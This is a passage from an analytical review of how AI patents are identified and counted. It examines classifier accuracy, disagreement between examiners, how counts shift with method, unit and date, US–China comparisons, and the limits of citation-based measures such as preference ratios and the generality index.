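Precision also depends on the share of AI documents in the test. About one in five of Fang and colleagues' test documents was positive, but most components are far rarer among patents in general. Their scores imply that the model wrongly labelled 14 of 1,973 anti-seeds, or 0.7%, as positive. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 ordinary patents belong to a component. The model would find about 183 of them and wrongly label about 70 others, so its precision would fall from 97% to 72%. This assumes that ordinary patents are as easy to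 reject as anti-seeds, but they are harder to reject.

According to the USPTO, the seeds came from searches and the anti-seeds from random sampling, though Fang and colleagues describe both as manually labelled. The USPTO also reports that examiners who checked 216 seeds found that 17 did not contain AI, so a model that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce such mistakes.

The newer model may still be better. PatentSBERTa is a more capable language model than word2vec, and Fang and colleagues found that patents labelled only by their model were closer, in citations and vocabulary, to the patents both models label than patents labelled only by the AIPD were. But the size of any improvement is unknown. Measuring it would require running both models on the same random sample of patents and having examiners read those patents.

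In *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime*, Erana and Finlayson (2024) measured how much scores fall on harder documents. Both later worked on AIPD 2023. They used seeds and anti-seeds from the USPTO as easy examples, and collected hard ones by having a simple program select the patents it classified with the least confidence. Students with at least two years of AI research experience labelled these, and the program updated its selection after every ten labels. This gave 395 hard positives and 754 hard negatives. Erana and Finlayson then trained each model on a balanced mix of easy and hard documents and tested it on other documents from the same mix.

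| Model | F1, easy documents | F1, hard documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original USPTO design | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Simple classifier using word counts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| BERT for Patents with CPC codes | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| BERT for Patents with CPC codes, citations and description | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on these tests. The model that did best on easy documents came third on the hard ones, and Erana and Finlayson conclude that testing only on seeds and anti-seeds gives a "misleading view" of performance. The hard scores don't estimate accuracy on all patents either, because most patents are nowhere near the boundary. But a classifier trained only on seeds and anti-seeds, like Fang and colleagues', has no cases near the boundary in its training data and could do worse on them than the models in the table.

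### Whether human disagreement sets a ceiling

The examiners who tested the original AIPD also disagreed with one another. In the random sample of 368 documents, both examiners labelled 31 as AI, and only one of the two labelled each of another 84 as AI. So they agreed on 27% of the documents that at least one of them considered AI. The fifth examiner decided that 9 of the 84 contained AI.

Toole and colleagues used these decisions to score the examiners, who had a precision of 34.8% and a recall of 81.6%. The examiners found far more of the AI documents than the model did, but an even larger share of their AI labels were wrong. However, this calculation understates the examiners' performance by giving disagreements too much weight, since it counts a document once when the two examiners agree and twice when they disagree. Counting every examiner's reading of every document once gives a precision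 of 49% and a recall of 89%, both well above the model's.

Pairolero and colleagues argue that inconsistent labels limit what a classifier trained on them can achieve. Whether they do depends on why the labelers disagree. Occasional misreadings of a claim tend to average out over many documents, so a model could become more reliable than any one examiner. But if examiners have different ideas of what AI is, the model is trained on conflicting definitions, and more labels will not help. Pairolero and colleagues suspect that this happened with AI hardware, where both students and examiners labeled the training data.

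Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as AI, so reading the patents more carefully would not settle it. Pairolero and colleagues note that many patents describe a system that receives a signal and processes it to produce a desired result, and that it is hard to decide when this amounts to AI, especially in planning and control.

However, people can agree much more closely. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Erana and Finlayson's students reached 0.806, while the examiners' kappa for the 368 documents works out at only 0.28. The examiners agreed on 77% of the documents, but chance alone would have produced agreement on 68%. The students were labelling patents that were hard for a program to classify, so patents that are hard for a program are not always hard for people.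 But the students worked in the same laboratory and may have shared an understanding of AI that the examiners would not accept.

A language model could apply one written definition to every document, which would remove differences between readers. Pairolero and colleagues did not use a language model, and they warn that it would be difficult to ensure that it followed the definition or applied it consistently to documents labelled at different times.

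Someone would still have to choose the definition of AI, and that choice greatly affects the share of documents counted as AI. In the examiners' random sample, the share is 8% if both examiners must agree, 11% after the fifth examiner's decisions, and 31% if one examiner is enough.

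## How counts and trends depend on method, unit and date

The choice of method affects the total number of AI patents, and can also change whether AI patenting appears to be speeding up, which companies lead it and how the United States compares with China. Hötte and colleagues tested this by applying four methods to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019: Cockburn's keywords, citations to AI research, WIPO's codes and phrases, and the labels in the original AIPD.

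### Four methods on the same patents

The growth rows give the increase in annual grants over each decade.

| | Keywords | Citations to AI research | WIPO | Original AIPD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patents labelled AI | 54,145 | 178,004 | 158,652 | 595,047 |
| Growth, 1990–1999 | 98% | 669% | 238% | 387% |
| Growth, 2000–2009 | 39% | 132% | 121% | 116% |
| Growth, 2010–2019 | 377% | 91% | 302% | 107% |

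Together, the four methods label about 732,000 patents as AI, but all four agree on only 10,062, or 1.37%. This share is low partly because the smallest set, from the keyword method, contains only 7.4% of the patents, and the overlap cannot be larger than that. But even among the keyword patents, only 19% are in all three of the other sets.

Hötte and colleagues also compared the methods in pairs, dividing the number of patents that both methods label by the number that either labels. The result was about 20% or less for every pair. Differences in size explain some of the low overlap, but the WIPO and citation sets are similar in size and could have matched closely. With an overlap of 20% or less, they share at most about 56,000 patents, roughly a third of each set.

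In 2019, AI made up 3% of all US grants under the narrowest method and 17% under the broadest. Keywords and WIPO's method show AI patenting speeding up sharply in the 2010s, while citations to research show it slowing down. Hötte and colleagues say that the AIPD also shows a slowdown, but its growth hardly changed between the last two decades. Keyword patents grew fastest in the 2010s but had the lowest average annual growth over the full thirty years, at 12%, compared with 13% to 15% for the others.

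Part of the acceleration may come from changes in vocabulary. In an earlier version of the study, Hötte and colleagues found that four terms (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) could identify most of the keyword patents. They warn that the results could reflect the recent popularity of a few buzzwords.

The AIPD's weak growth may partly come from its model. Pairolero and colleagues report that from 2015 to 2018 the annual count was fairly flat in the original AIPD but rose slightly with the updated model.

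### What the methods agree on

AI patenting grew in every decade under all four methods, and its share of US grants rose from 1–2% in the 1990s to at least 3% in 2019. Any of the methods is therefore enough to support the general claim that AI patenting has increased a great deal since 1990.

IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the top five companies under all four methods. IBM is always first, with 5% to 9% of commercial AI patents. This is weaker evidence of leadership in AI than it seems, because IBM received more US patents of all kinds than any other company in most of these years and would probably lead almost any large set of computing patents. Lower ranks vary more by method. Samsung is in the top five under three methods but outside the top ten under citations to research, where Apple is fourth. The keyword ranking includes the robot maker Fanuc and the carmaker Honda, probably because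 many of the keywords concern robotics.

None of the methods shows a clear rise in the concentration of patent ownership. Hötte and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' shares. It equals 1 if a single company holds every patent and approaches 0 if thousands of companies hold a few each. The index stayed between 0.006 and 0.016 across all methods and decades. The AIPD's overall value of 0.014 is equivalent to about 70 companies with equal shares. The index covers only patents, so a few companies could still control most of the computing power and data.

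Estimates of how much AI invention depends on public funding differ much more between the methods. From 2010 to 2017, 52% of the AI patents that cite AI research had public support, compared with 22% of those in the AIPD. Universities own 10% of the first group and 3% of the second.

### Documents, grants, families and shares

Researchers who agree on which inventions are AI can still get different totals if they count different units. Google's transformer invention can be counted as six US patent documents, three grants, three published applications or one family.

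The AIPD counts documents, so it usually counts an invention once when the USPTO publishes the application and again if the office grants a patent. Faster examination can therefore raise the count even if inventors file no more applications. The series also has a break in 2001, when the USPTO began publishing applications, because before then it could contain only grants. Counting only grants is safer for a trend that starts before 2001.

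Counting families avoids most of this duplication. According to a WIPO announcement on the website of the Belarusian patent office (NCIP, 2026), the number of generative AI families published worldwide rose about 170% between 2023 and 2025, from about 14,000 to over 37,800. WIPO's count of international families, which have publications in at least two jurisdictions, rose only 71%, from 1,931 to 3,297. WIPO regards these as the inventions applicants value most, since filing abroad is expensive. The gap between the two growth rates may narrow a little, because some recent families have probably not yet had their second publication.

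Measuring AI patents as a share of all patents removes the effect of changes that affect every field, such as a hiring freeze at the patent office. However, the share can also rise because other fields shrink. If AI grants stay at 60,000 while total grants fall from 350,000 to 310,000, the AI share rises from 17% to 19%.

Differences in method and unit can together produce very different counts. Pairolero and colleagues compare the original AIPD with CSET's narrower worldwide data. They report CSET's 2020 totals as just over 10,000 patents and around 65,000 applications. With its threshold lowered to 35%, the AIPD has nearly 150,000 documents for that year from the USPTO alone. They conclude that CSET's method undercounts AI.

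CSET's 2020 figures are a poor basis for this comparison, however, because its data ended in March of that year and 75,000 documents would be more than a quarter of everything it had found since 2000. The figures may be a projection or refer to a different period. CSET's full total of 287,532 documents over two decades is a safer basis. That is less than two years of AIPD documents at the 2020 rate, so CSET still finds far fewer documents.

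### How a growing field can appear to decline

Patent counts also depend on which date the researcher uses. The first filing date is closest to when the invention was made, but the most recent filings are not yet public. Counts by publication or grant date are complete for recent years, but they cover older inventions.

Suppose inventors file patent applications for 1,000 AI inventions in 2020, and the number rises by 100 every year, before and after. The USPTO publishes all the applications after eighteen months and eventually grants patents on 60%. Of these grants, 10% come in the first calendar year after filing, 30% in the second, 30% in the third, 20% in the fourth and 10% in the fifth. A researcher downloads the data at the end of 2025.

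| Year | Inventions filed | Published applications, by filing year | Granted patents, by filing year | Granted patents, by grant year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 426 |
| 2021 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 594 | 486 |
| 2022 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 504 | 546 |
| 2023 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 312 | 606 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 700 | 84 | 666 |
| 2025 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 726 |

Counted by filing year, applications fall sharply after 2023 and patents decline from 2021, although inventors filed more every year. These declines reflect truncation, which means that recent years are undercounted because some documents have not yet been published. Truncation is obvious when the count falls to zero, but for patents filed in 2021 and 2022 an analyst could mistake it for a slowdown. The application series should therefore end in 2023 and the patent series in 2020.

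Counting patents by grant year avoids the false decline, but the 726 patents granted in 2025 come from applications filed about three years earlier on average. If real lags are similar, many of the AI patents granted in 2025 come from applications filed around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the count barely reflects the research that followed.

Because patent applications are published some time after filing, recent counts by filing year are too low, while counts by publication year are only out of date. Commentators sometimes confuse the two. Loeb & Loeb's *An Explosion of GenAI Patent Filings* (2026) cites WIPO's figure of over 56,000 generative AI families published in 2024 and 2025, then says the recent numbers are probably higher because of the wait for publication. WIPO counts these families by publication year, so the wait does not make its figure too low.

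Incomplete periods can also create a false decline. According to Tech Monitor's *AI patent activity*, AI patent publications peaked at 110,941 in the third quarter of 2025 and had "moderated" to 56,585 by the second quarter of 2026. But its annual total runs only to May, so the second-quarter figure probably covers only two months. At the same monthly rate, a full quarter would have about 85,000 publications, a fall of 23% instead of 49%. Some of that fall could be ordinary variation between quarters.

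### Estimating the missing years

Researchers can estimate recent patent application counts from information that becomes public earlier, a method called nowcasting. The 2007 OECD working paper *Nowcasting Patent Indicators* did this for applications to the European Patent Office. Many applicants first file an international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty and later decide whether to continue it in Europe. The international application becomes public before they decide. If 1,000 are public and 60% of similar applications have continued in the past, the estimate is 600 European applications.

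The OECD found that nowcasting gave robust estimates up to two years before the present, instead of four, but predictions were difficult for countries with few patents. The OECD's 2025 study of AI patents also includes a method for nowcasting international AI patent applications.

A similar correction works for US grants. In the example, 312 of the inventions filed in 2023 had patents by the end of 2025. If earlier experience shows that 40% of eventual grants arrive by then, the estimated total is 312 ÷ 0.40 = 780. For 2024, the estimate is 84 ÷ 0.10 = 840. Both are correct, but the 2024 estimate is much more sensitive to changes in examination. If examiners had sped up and issued 15% of the eventual grants by then, the count would be 126 and the estimate, still dividing by 0.10, would be 1,260, which is 50% above the true figure. The researcher should also base the percentages on earlier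 AI patents, since examination times differ between fields.

### Why the AIPD threshold changes over time

The updated AIPD needs a threshold of 81% to match the original's estimated total for 2000–2014, but 90% from 2017, because the two models' counts grow at different rates. Suppose the original counts 100 documents in both an early and a late year, while the update, at its usual 50% threshold, counts 130 in the early year and 160 in the late one. Matching the original means removing 30 documents in the early year and 60 in the late one, so the late year requires a stricter threshold.

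The gap may have widened because the update, trained on newer examples, identifies recent kinds of AI that the original misses. In that case, raising the update's threshold to match the original's totals would remove real growth. Alternatively, the update may label too many recent documents as AI, and the higher threshold would remove false labels. Matching the totals cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, examiners would have to read random samples from before 2015 and after 2016.

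A researcher who switches from 81% to 90% partway through a series should therefore also show the results at a fixed threshold. Pairolero and colleagues also give a threshold of 93% for reproducing the total published for the original model at 50%. The 93% threshold is useful for extending an old study, but it carries over the original model's errors in the total.

### The United States and China

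Fang and colleagues applied their classifier to patents granted by the US and Chinese patent offices.

| 2023 | US office | Chinese office |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI patents granted | 48,197 | 183,302 |
| All patents granted | 227,499 | 895,488 |
| AI share | 21.2% | 20.5% |

The same data can show China far ahead of the United States in AI patenting, level with it or only just catching up, depending on the measure and the period. China granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the United States, but AI patents made up almost the same share of all patents granted in each country. That share has risen much faster in China, where it was 3% in 2014, compared with 15% in the United States. Over the whole period from 2010 to 2023, the AI patent totals are nearly equal, at 659,504 for the US office and 651,629 for the Chinese one, although China has granted more each year since 2020.

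The US total for 2023 is too low. Fang and colleagues studied utility patents, and the USPTO granted a little over 310,000 of those that year, so their data seem to lack more than a quarter of them. Their own figures for earlier years also suggest that the 2023 total is too low. Dividing the 659,504 AI patents by the average AI share of 16.2% gives about 4.1 million US patents over the period, or about 290,000 a year.

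If the missing patents resemble the rest, the AI share is still about 21%, but the number of US AI patents rises to about 66,000 and China's lead falls from 3.8 times to 2.8 times. Fang and colleagues also report that US patenting has declined since 2020, in AI and in other fields. Missing records would exaggerate that decline.

The Chinese labels are also harder to judge. Fang and colleagues trained their classifier on US patents and checked its Chinese results through citations and vocabulary. Those checks suggest the labelled patents are related to AI, but they do not measure precision or recall for Chinese patents.

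### The latest counts

The USPTO's AI labels end in 2023, so newer figures come from other organisations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI data, patent offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up 8.2% from 2023. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) counts 107,279 AI patent grants for 2025, up 83% in three years.

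| Source | What it counts | Year | Number |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stanford HAI | AI patents granted worldwide | 2024 | 131,121 |
| Stanford HAI | AI patents granted, US part | 2024 | about 15,900 |
| IFI CLAIMS | AI patents granted worldwide | 2025 | 107,279 |
| WIPO, via NCIP | Generative AI families published worldwide | 2025 | over 37,800 |
| WIPO | Generative AI families published in two or more jurisdictions | 2025 | 3,297 |
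| Fang and colleagues | AI patents granted by the USPTO | 2023 | 48,197 |

Combining the Stanford and IFI figures in one series would show AI grants falling 18% in a year, although each source reports growth. The US figures differ even more. Stanford HAI's US count for 2024 is about a third of what Fang and colleagues found for 2023, even though their count omits some patents. Stanford HAI's text gives the 2024 count as 15,290, but its chart gives 15,920, which fits its stated US share of 12.1%, so the text probably has two digits reversed. Stanford HAI also puts China's share at 74.2%, about six times the US share.

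WIPO's figures imply a much larger total for AI as a whole. Generative AI accounts for 8.7% of published AI families, so if that percentage refers to 2025, about 430,000 AI families were published that year. This is four times the number of grants IFI counted for the same year, partly because many published applications never become patents or have not yet done so.

A country's total also depends on how a source assigns patents to countries. NCSES's *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026) counts 954 AI families for India in 2024, while Stanford HAI counts about 530 patents. NCSES divides each family among countries by where its inventors live, so a family with two inventors in the United States and one in India adds a third of a family to India's count. NCSES also uses its own definition of AI, so the way it assigns families to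 countries may explain only part of the gap.

Press reports can miss these distinctions. Axios reported that generative AI accounted for 16% of AI patents globally and agentic AI, software that carries out tasks on its own, for 15%. IFI Claims gives those percentages for US applications and puts agentic AI at 9% of applications worldwide.

IFI found that US AI grants rose steeply from 2018 to 2023 and have since fallen by about 7%. Truncation cannot explain the fall, because IFI counts patents when the USPTO grants them. A general slowdown at the office cannot explain it either, because the USPTO granted slightly more patents in 2025 than in 2023. AI's share of US grants under IFI's definition has therefore fallen by roughly a tenth, although IFI's count of US generative AI patents grew 11% in the latest year.

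## Citations as evidence of technology linkages

Researchers usually use citations to study which fields AI inventions draw on and which inventors outside AI build on them, since counts of AI patents don't show either. Backward citations are the earlier documents that a patent cites, and forward citations are the later patents that cite it. When many medical patents cite a machine-learning patent, the citations show that knowledge flowed from AI into medicine only if the medical inventors knew about the earlier patent, and often they did not.

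### Who adds the citations, and why

Patent citations serve a legal purpose by listing the earlier work that bears on whether the invention is new and non-obvious. US applicants have a "duty of candor" to disclose any relevant earlier work they know about, and hiding it can make the patent unenforceable. But they have no duty to search for earlier work, so they may be better off not looking.

*Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research* (Jaffe and de Rassenfosse, 2016) reviews several decades of research on patent citations. It stresses that the inventor, the patent attorney and the examiner all influence a patent's citation list, each for different reasons. For example, attorneys add citations from their own files. One study in the review found that patents drafted by outside law firms were more likely to cite documents the firm already knew.

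The USPTO has reported examiners' and applicants' citations separately only since 2001. Using the new data, Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents. Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, then analysed every US patent granted from 2001 to 2003. They found that the examiners' share was higher in computing, communications and electronics, and for foreign applicants and owners of many patents. These fields, applicants and owners are all common among AI patents.

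The two-thirds figure is the average of each patent's examiner share, so it doesn't mean that examiners add two-thirds of all citations. Suppose nine patents have 10 citations each, 7 of them from examiners, and a tenth patent has 210, all from the applicant. The examiners' average share is 63%, but they add only 63 of the 300 citations, or 21%.

Very long lists like the tenth patent's now account for a large share of references. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020), in *Patent citations reexamined*, found that in recent years fewer than 5% of patents, each with more than 100 references, produced 46.8% of all references. Examiners told them that it is extremely difficult to review so many references in the time available. A few applicants who list everything they can find therefore have a large influence on any measure that weights citations equally.

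Other applicants may disclose too little. Ryan Lampe (2012) estimated that applicants withheld 21% to 33% of the relevant citations they knew about, and 25% to 42% in computing and electronics. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2023) reassessed this estimate in *Strategic Citation* and found no evidence of withholding. Applicants can still miss relevant work because they did not search for it.

### How well citations track knowledge

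The most direct way to test whether citations reflect technology linkages is to ask inventors. In a survey published in 2000, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty asked inventors how their work had depended on earlier inventions. Inventors were much more likely to report an influence when there was a citation, but as many as half of the citations did not correspond to any reported influence. Roach and Cohen later compared citations with reports from managers of research laboratories and found that citations missed some flows of knowledge and sometimes appeared where no knowledge had flowed.

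An examiner's citation can be good evidence that two inventions are technically related, because the examiner compared them, but it is weak evidence that the inventor learned from the cited work. Examiners' citations also predict better than applicants' citations whether an owner will pay to keep a patent in force, according to research that Jaffe and de Rassenfosse cite. Which citations to use therefore depends on whether the question is about learning or technical similarity. But an applicant's citations may come from the attorney rather than the inventor, and an examiner may repeat works that the applicant has already listed, as happened with the transformer patent.

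The meaning of a citation has also changed over time. Kuhn and colleagues compared the texts of citing and cited patents and found that their average similarity has fallen considerably. If patents in every field now cite more distantly related work, AI patents will have more links to other fields too, which could make AI appear to spread when it hasn't. A researcher can check for this by measuring the same trend among non-AI patents.

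### The citation-preference ratio

Large fields receive many citations simply because they contain many patents. Fang and colleagues adjust for size by comparing the citations a field receives with the number of patents it contains:

preference of A for B = share of A's outside citations that go to B ÷ B's share of patents outside A

Outside citations are citations from patents in group A to patents outside it. Suppose group A consists of AI patents and makes 1,000 outside citations, of which 300 (30%) go to medical imaging, a field with 5% of the outside patents. The ratio is 30 ÷ 5 = 6, so the group cites medical imaging six times as often as it would if its outside citations were random. A ratio of 1 would mean that it cites the field as often as expected by chance.

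Irrelevant citations usually lower a ratio like this one. If half of the group's citations were random, only 17.5% would go to medical imaging and the ratio would be 3.5. But examiners search for technically similar patents, so their citations could also raise the ratio.

The maximum ratio is lower for larger fields, so ratios for fields of very different sizes are hard to compare. The ratio can reach 20 for a field with 5% of the outside patents, but only 1.25 for a field with 80%.

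A strong preference can also involve few citations. To study links between US research institutions and companies, Fang and colleagues calculate a similar ratio for each type of owner and rescale the results to sum to 1. Institutions' AI patents score 0.898 for citing other institutions and 0.102 for citing companies. Fang and colleagues call this an "ivory tower" and conclude that academic inventors mostly build on academic work.

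The scores do not support that conclusion. Hötte and colleagues found that universities and other non-profits own about 5% of the AI patents in the original AIPD. If institutions own 5% of the patents available to cite, a score of 0.898 would mean that 32% of their citations go to other institutions and 68% go to companies. Companies' score of 0.475 for citing institutions would represent fewer than 5% of their citations, although it sounds like heavy reliance on public research.

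### Using citations to check AI labels

Fang and colleagues also used the preference ratio to test their own classifier. They grouped US patents by whether only their model, only the AIPD, both, or neither labeled them as AI. They treated the patents labeled by both as the most certain AI patents, then measured how strongly each disputed group was linked to them by averaging the ratios in both directions.

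In every type of AI that Fang and colleagues tested, the patents labelled only by their model had stronger links to this benchmark than those labelled only by the AIPD. The difference was especially large for language processing, knowledge processing, and planning and control. The patents labelled only by their model also had ratios below 1 with the patents that neither method labels. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that their model finds real AI patents that the AIPD misses.

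Fang and colleagues' check is partly circular because their own classifier helps determine the benchmark. The AIPD also helps determine it, but the test still favours whichever classifier defines AI more narrowly. Suppose one classifier labels only image-recognition patents, while another also labels language patents but misses a few image patents. The patents with both labels will all be about images. The image patents that only the first classifier found will cite them often, while the language patents that only the second found will rarely do so. The first classifier would score better, even though every label from the second was correct. Fang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing each type of AI separately, but it can still arise within a type.

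Another problem is that Fang and colleagues trained their model on the USPTO's examples, and the USPTO had left out any negative example with a direct citation link to a positive one. This makes it less surprising that the patents the model labels as AI tend to cite one another. The AIPD's training data have the same problem, so it doesn't explain why the newer model did better.

Citation evidence matters more for the Chinese labels, which have no equivalent benchmark. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese patents labelled as AI had much stronger citation links to US AI patents than other Chinese patents did. This shows that the model picks out related technology in both countries, but not that the technology is AI. A classifier for bicycles would pass the same test, since bicycle patents in one country tend to cite bicycle patents in the other.

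### Citations between the United States and China

Fang and colleagues used another ratio to study whether the United States and China still build on each other's technology. For Chinese patents, it is:

(citations to US patents ÷ existing US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ existing Chinese patents)

Suppose there are 8 million existing US patents and 5 million existing Chinese ones, and in one year Chinese AI patents cite the US patents 4,000 times and the Chinese patents 10,000 times. That is 0.0005 citations per US patent and 0.002 per Chinese patent, a ratio of 0.25, so the average US patent receives a quarter as many of these citations as the average Chinese one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the average patent from each country is cited equally often.

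The ratios have risen in both directions since about 2005, so Fang and colleagues find little evidence that the US and China are separating technologically. However, Chinese AI patents cite US patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while US AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other US patents do. This imbalance is largest in algorithms and data-intensive AI, and smaller in hardware.

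An earlier study of many technologies by Han, Jiang and Mei found that the US and Chinese patent systems grew closer in the early 2000s but have recently moved apart. Fang and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because they focus on AI. But their ratios for non-AI patents also rise, so the focus on AI cannot fully explain the difference.

The ratio also depends on the age of the patents available to cite. The US data go back to 1976 and include many patents too old to attract citations, while most Chinese patents are recent. This makes Chinese inventors' interest in current US technology look weaker than it is. As the Chinese patents age, the ratio for Chinese citations to US patents could rise even if inventors' citation habits stayed the same.

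A citation between patent offices does not always mean that knowledge moved between countries. Foreign companies such as Canon, Samsung and Sony are among the leading owners of US AI patents, so a Chinese patent that cites one of Samsung's US patents can count as relying on US technology. Microsoft is among the leading owners of Chinese patents in several types of AI. When one of its Chinese patents cites one of its US patents, knowledge may have moved only within the company.

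Patent offices favour local documents. In a study of inventions with patent filings in both the United States and Europe, more than 65% of the patents cited at the US office were American, compared with less than 40% at the European office. Because the inventions were the same, most of the difference must come from the applicants' disclosures and the examiners' searches. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse note that US examiners should provide a translation of any foreign-language document they use to reject an application, which gives them a reason to prefer documents in English. Comparing AI with non-AI patents at the same office removes some of this bias, unless examiners of AI patents search differently from other examiners.

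*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) compares countries using AI patents granted worldwide from 2010 to 2023. China has 220,463 of these patents and the United States has 80,371, but the United States leads in citation impact. Part of that lead is probably because US patents tend to have long reference lists and cite other US patents disproportionately.

The study also uses a gravity model, a method from trade economics that predicts the flow between two countries from their size and the distance between them. A country with 1% more AI patenting exchanges about 0.7% more citations. Distance and shared culture matter less once the model includes each country's AI capability and how similar their technologies are. European Union membership has no significant effect.

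### The generality index

The preference ratio measures the link between two groups. To measure how widely a technology spreads, researchers often use the generality index, which is based on the share of forward citations that come from each technology class:

generality = 1 − the sum of the squared shares

The generality index is 0 if every citation comes from one class and approaches 1 if the citations are spread thinly over many classes. If the later patents that cite an AI patent are 50% in computing, 30% in medicine and 20% in transport, the index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.

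If the patent offices divide the computing class into two equal parts, the shares become 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the index rises to 0.745. The technology appears more general, although the same patents cite the same invention. Any such split can have this effect, including the division of image recognition between G06K and G06V. The reverse happens if the offices merge two classes.

The index is also too low for patents with few citations. With two citations, the highest possible score is 0.5, even if the patent is useful in dozens of fields. A patent whose true generality was 0.62 would score 0.31 on average. Multiplying the index by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of citations, removes this bias on average. But the corrected score for one patent with two citations can only be 0 or 1, so it is an imprecise measure of that patent's generality.

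Another weakness is that the index treats all classes as equally far apart, so citations from two branches of computing add as much variety as citations from computing and surgery. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse describe a study in which "wacky" patents, which a WIPO employee had chosen for their futility, scored higher on generality than ordinary patents. Another study found that electricity patents from the 1920s were less general than chemical and mechanical patents, although economists often use electricity as an example of a general purpose technology.

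Hötte and colleagues calculated generality for each of their four sets of AI patents as a whole, using broad CPC sections, classes and narrower subclasses. They also measured the citation lag, the average number of years from a patent's grant until other patents cite it.

| | Keywords | Citations to AI research | WIPO | Original AIPD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Generality, sections | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
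| Generality, classes | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Generality, subclasses | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Citation lag, all years | 10.2 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Citation lag, patents from 1990–1999 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| Citation lag, patents from 2000–2009 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Citation lag, patents from 2010–2019 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Keyword patents are the most general at every level of the classification, but the gap almost disappears when the categories are narrow. All four scores also rise as the categories get narrower, for the same reason that splitting the computing class raised the score in the example. A generality score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which level it uses.

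Some of the difference between the sets probably comes from which patents they contain. For example, 31% of the keyword patents have a code in the CPC section that includes robots, compared with 4% of those in the AIPD. A set that includes both software and machine patents is likely to attract citations from a wider range of fields.

Hötte and colleagues also leave out citations from within the same class, so their index measures how evenly the outside citations are spread, regardless of how many there are. Suppose one technology gets 10 of its 1,000 citations from outside its class and another gets 900 of its 1,000. If each technology's outside citations are divided equally among five classes, both score 0.80, even though the second is cited far more outside its own class.

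On this index, AI patents are less general than US patents as a whole. Hötte and colleagues regard this as natural, since the full set covers every technology. When they instead count the average number of different classes that cite each patent, AI patents are more general than patents overall. But a patent that is cited more often has more chances to be cited by a new class, so this measure partly reflects the number of citations.

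Researchers often treat long citation lags as a sign of a general purpose technology, because other industries need time to adapt to it. Keyword patents have the longest average lag, but lags differ much less between the sets than between decades. The data end in 2019, so a patent granted in 2015 cannot have a lag of more than four years. The fall in lags from about 14 years to 4 therefore does not mean that inventors now adopt AI faster.

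### How wrong labels weaken links

All these measures become less accurate when some of the labelled patents are not AI. Suppose that 10% of the citations in real AI patents go to medical imaging, compared with 2% in other patents. In a set with the original AIPD's precision of 40.5%, the measured share is:

0.405 × 10% + 0.595 × 2% = 5.2%

The measured link is only about half as strong as the real one. The comparison group also includes AI patents that the classifier missed. In the USPTO's test of the original AIPD, 25 of the 331 documents without an AI label did contain AI. If that is typical, the unlabelled patents would appear to send 2.6% of their citations to medical imaging. AI patents would then appear to cite the field only twice as often as other patents, when they really cite it five times as often.

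Wrong labels can also make a link look stronger than it is. If 1% of real AI patents' citations went to textiles, compared with 3% for other patents, AI's measured share would be 2.2% with the same labels. Mislabelling therefore makes AI look more like the rest of technology in both cases.

These calculations assume that the wrongly labelled patents have the same citation patterns as average non-AI patents, but many are ordinary software or control patents that resemble AI. If 6% of their citations went to medical imaging, the measured share would be 7.6%. To correct for this, a researcher would need to read a sample of the labelled patents to find out how precise the labels are and what the wrongly labelled patents cite.

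### Citations between patents and papers

Patents also cite scientific papers, which is especially important in AI because researchers often publish their methods. The transformer patent, for example, cites 30 research works but only one other patent document.

Applicants supply the vast majority of US patents' references to papers and other publications outside the patent system, according to research that Jaffe and de Rassenfosse review, so these references depend less on examiners. Roach and Cohen found that the references were a better guide to knowledge from public research than companies' citations to patents from universities and public laboratories. However, a study of fewer than 100 Dutch patents found no relationship between the number of such references and how much the inventors said they relied on science.

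*Discoverability matters* (2026) points out that a citation to a paper may acknowledge a real scientific input, satisfy a disclosure rule or merely provide background. The duty of candor may add many citations made to satisfy disclosure rules. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a way to test whether a cited paper is related to the invention, which uses a language model to compare each patent with published papers and then checks whether the papers the patent cites are among the 1,000 most similar. Cited papers that rank much lower are more likely to be unrelated to the invention, although an inventor can also learn from a paper in a distant field.

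Papers cite patents much less often than patents cite papers. In a sample of engineering research, *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* finds that 2.0% of articles with reference lists cite a patent, while patents cite 7.3% of the articles in a larger set. The figures for AI papers are even lower, though the 2025 study does not focus on AI.

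Li and Bu (2026), in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, searched 189,073 AI-related articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of mainly biomedical research. Only 746 of them, or 0.4%, had a reference marked as a patent. The number that cite patents is probably higher, because the search relied on the archive's reference labels.

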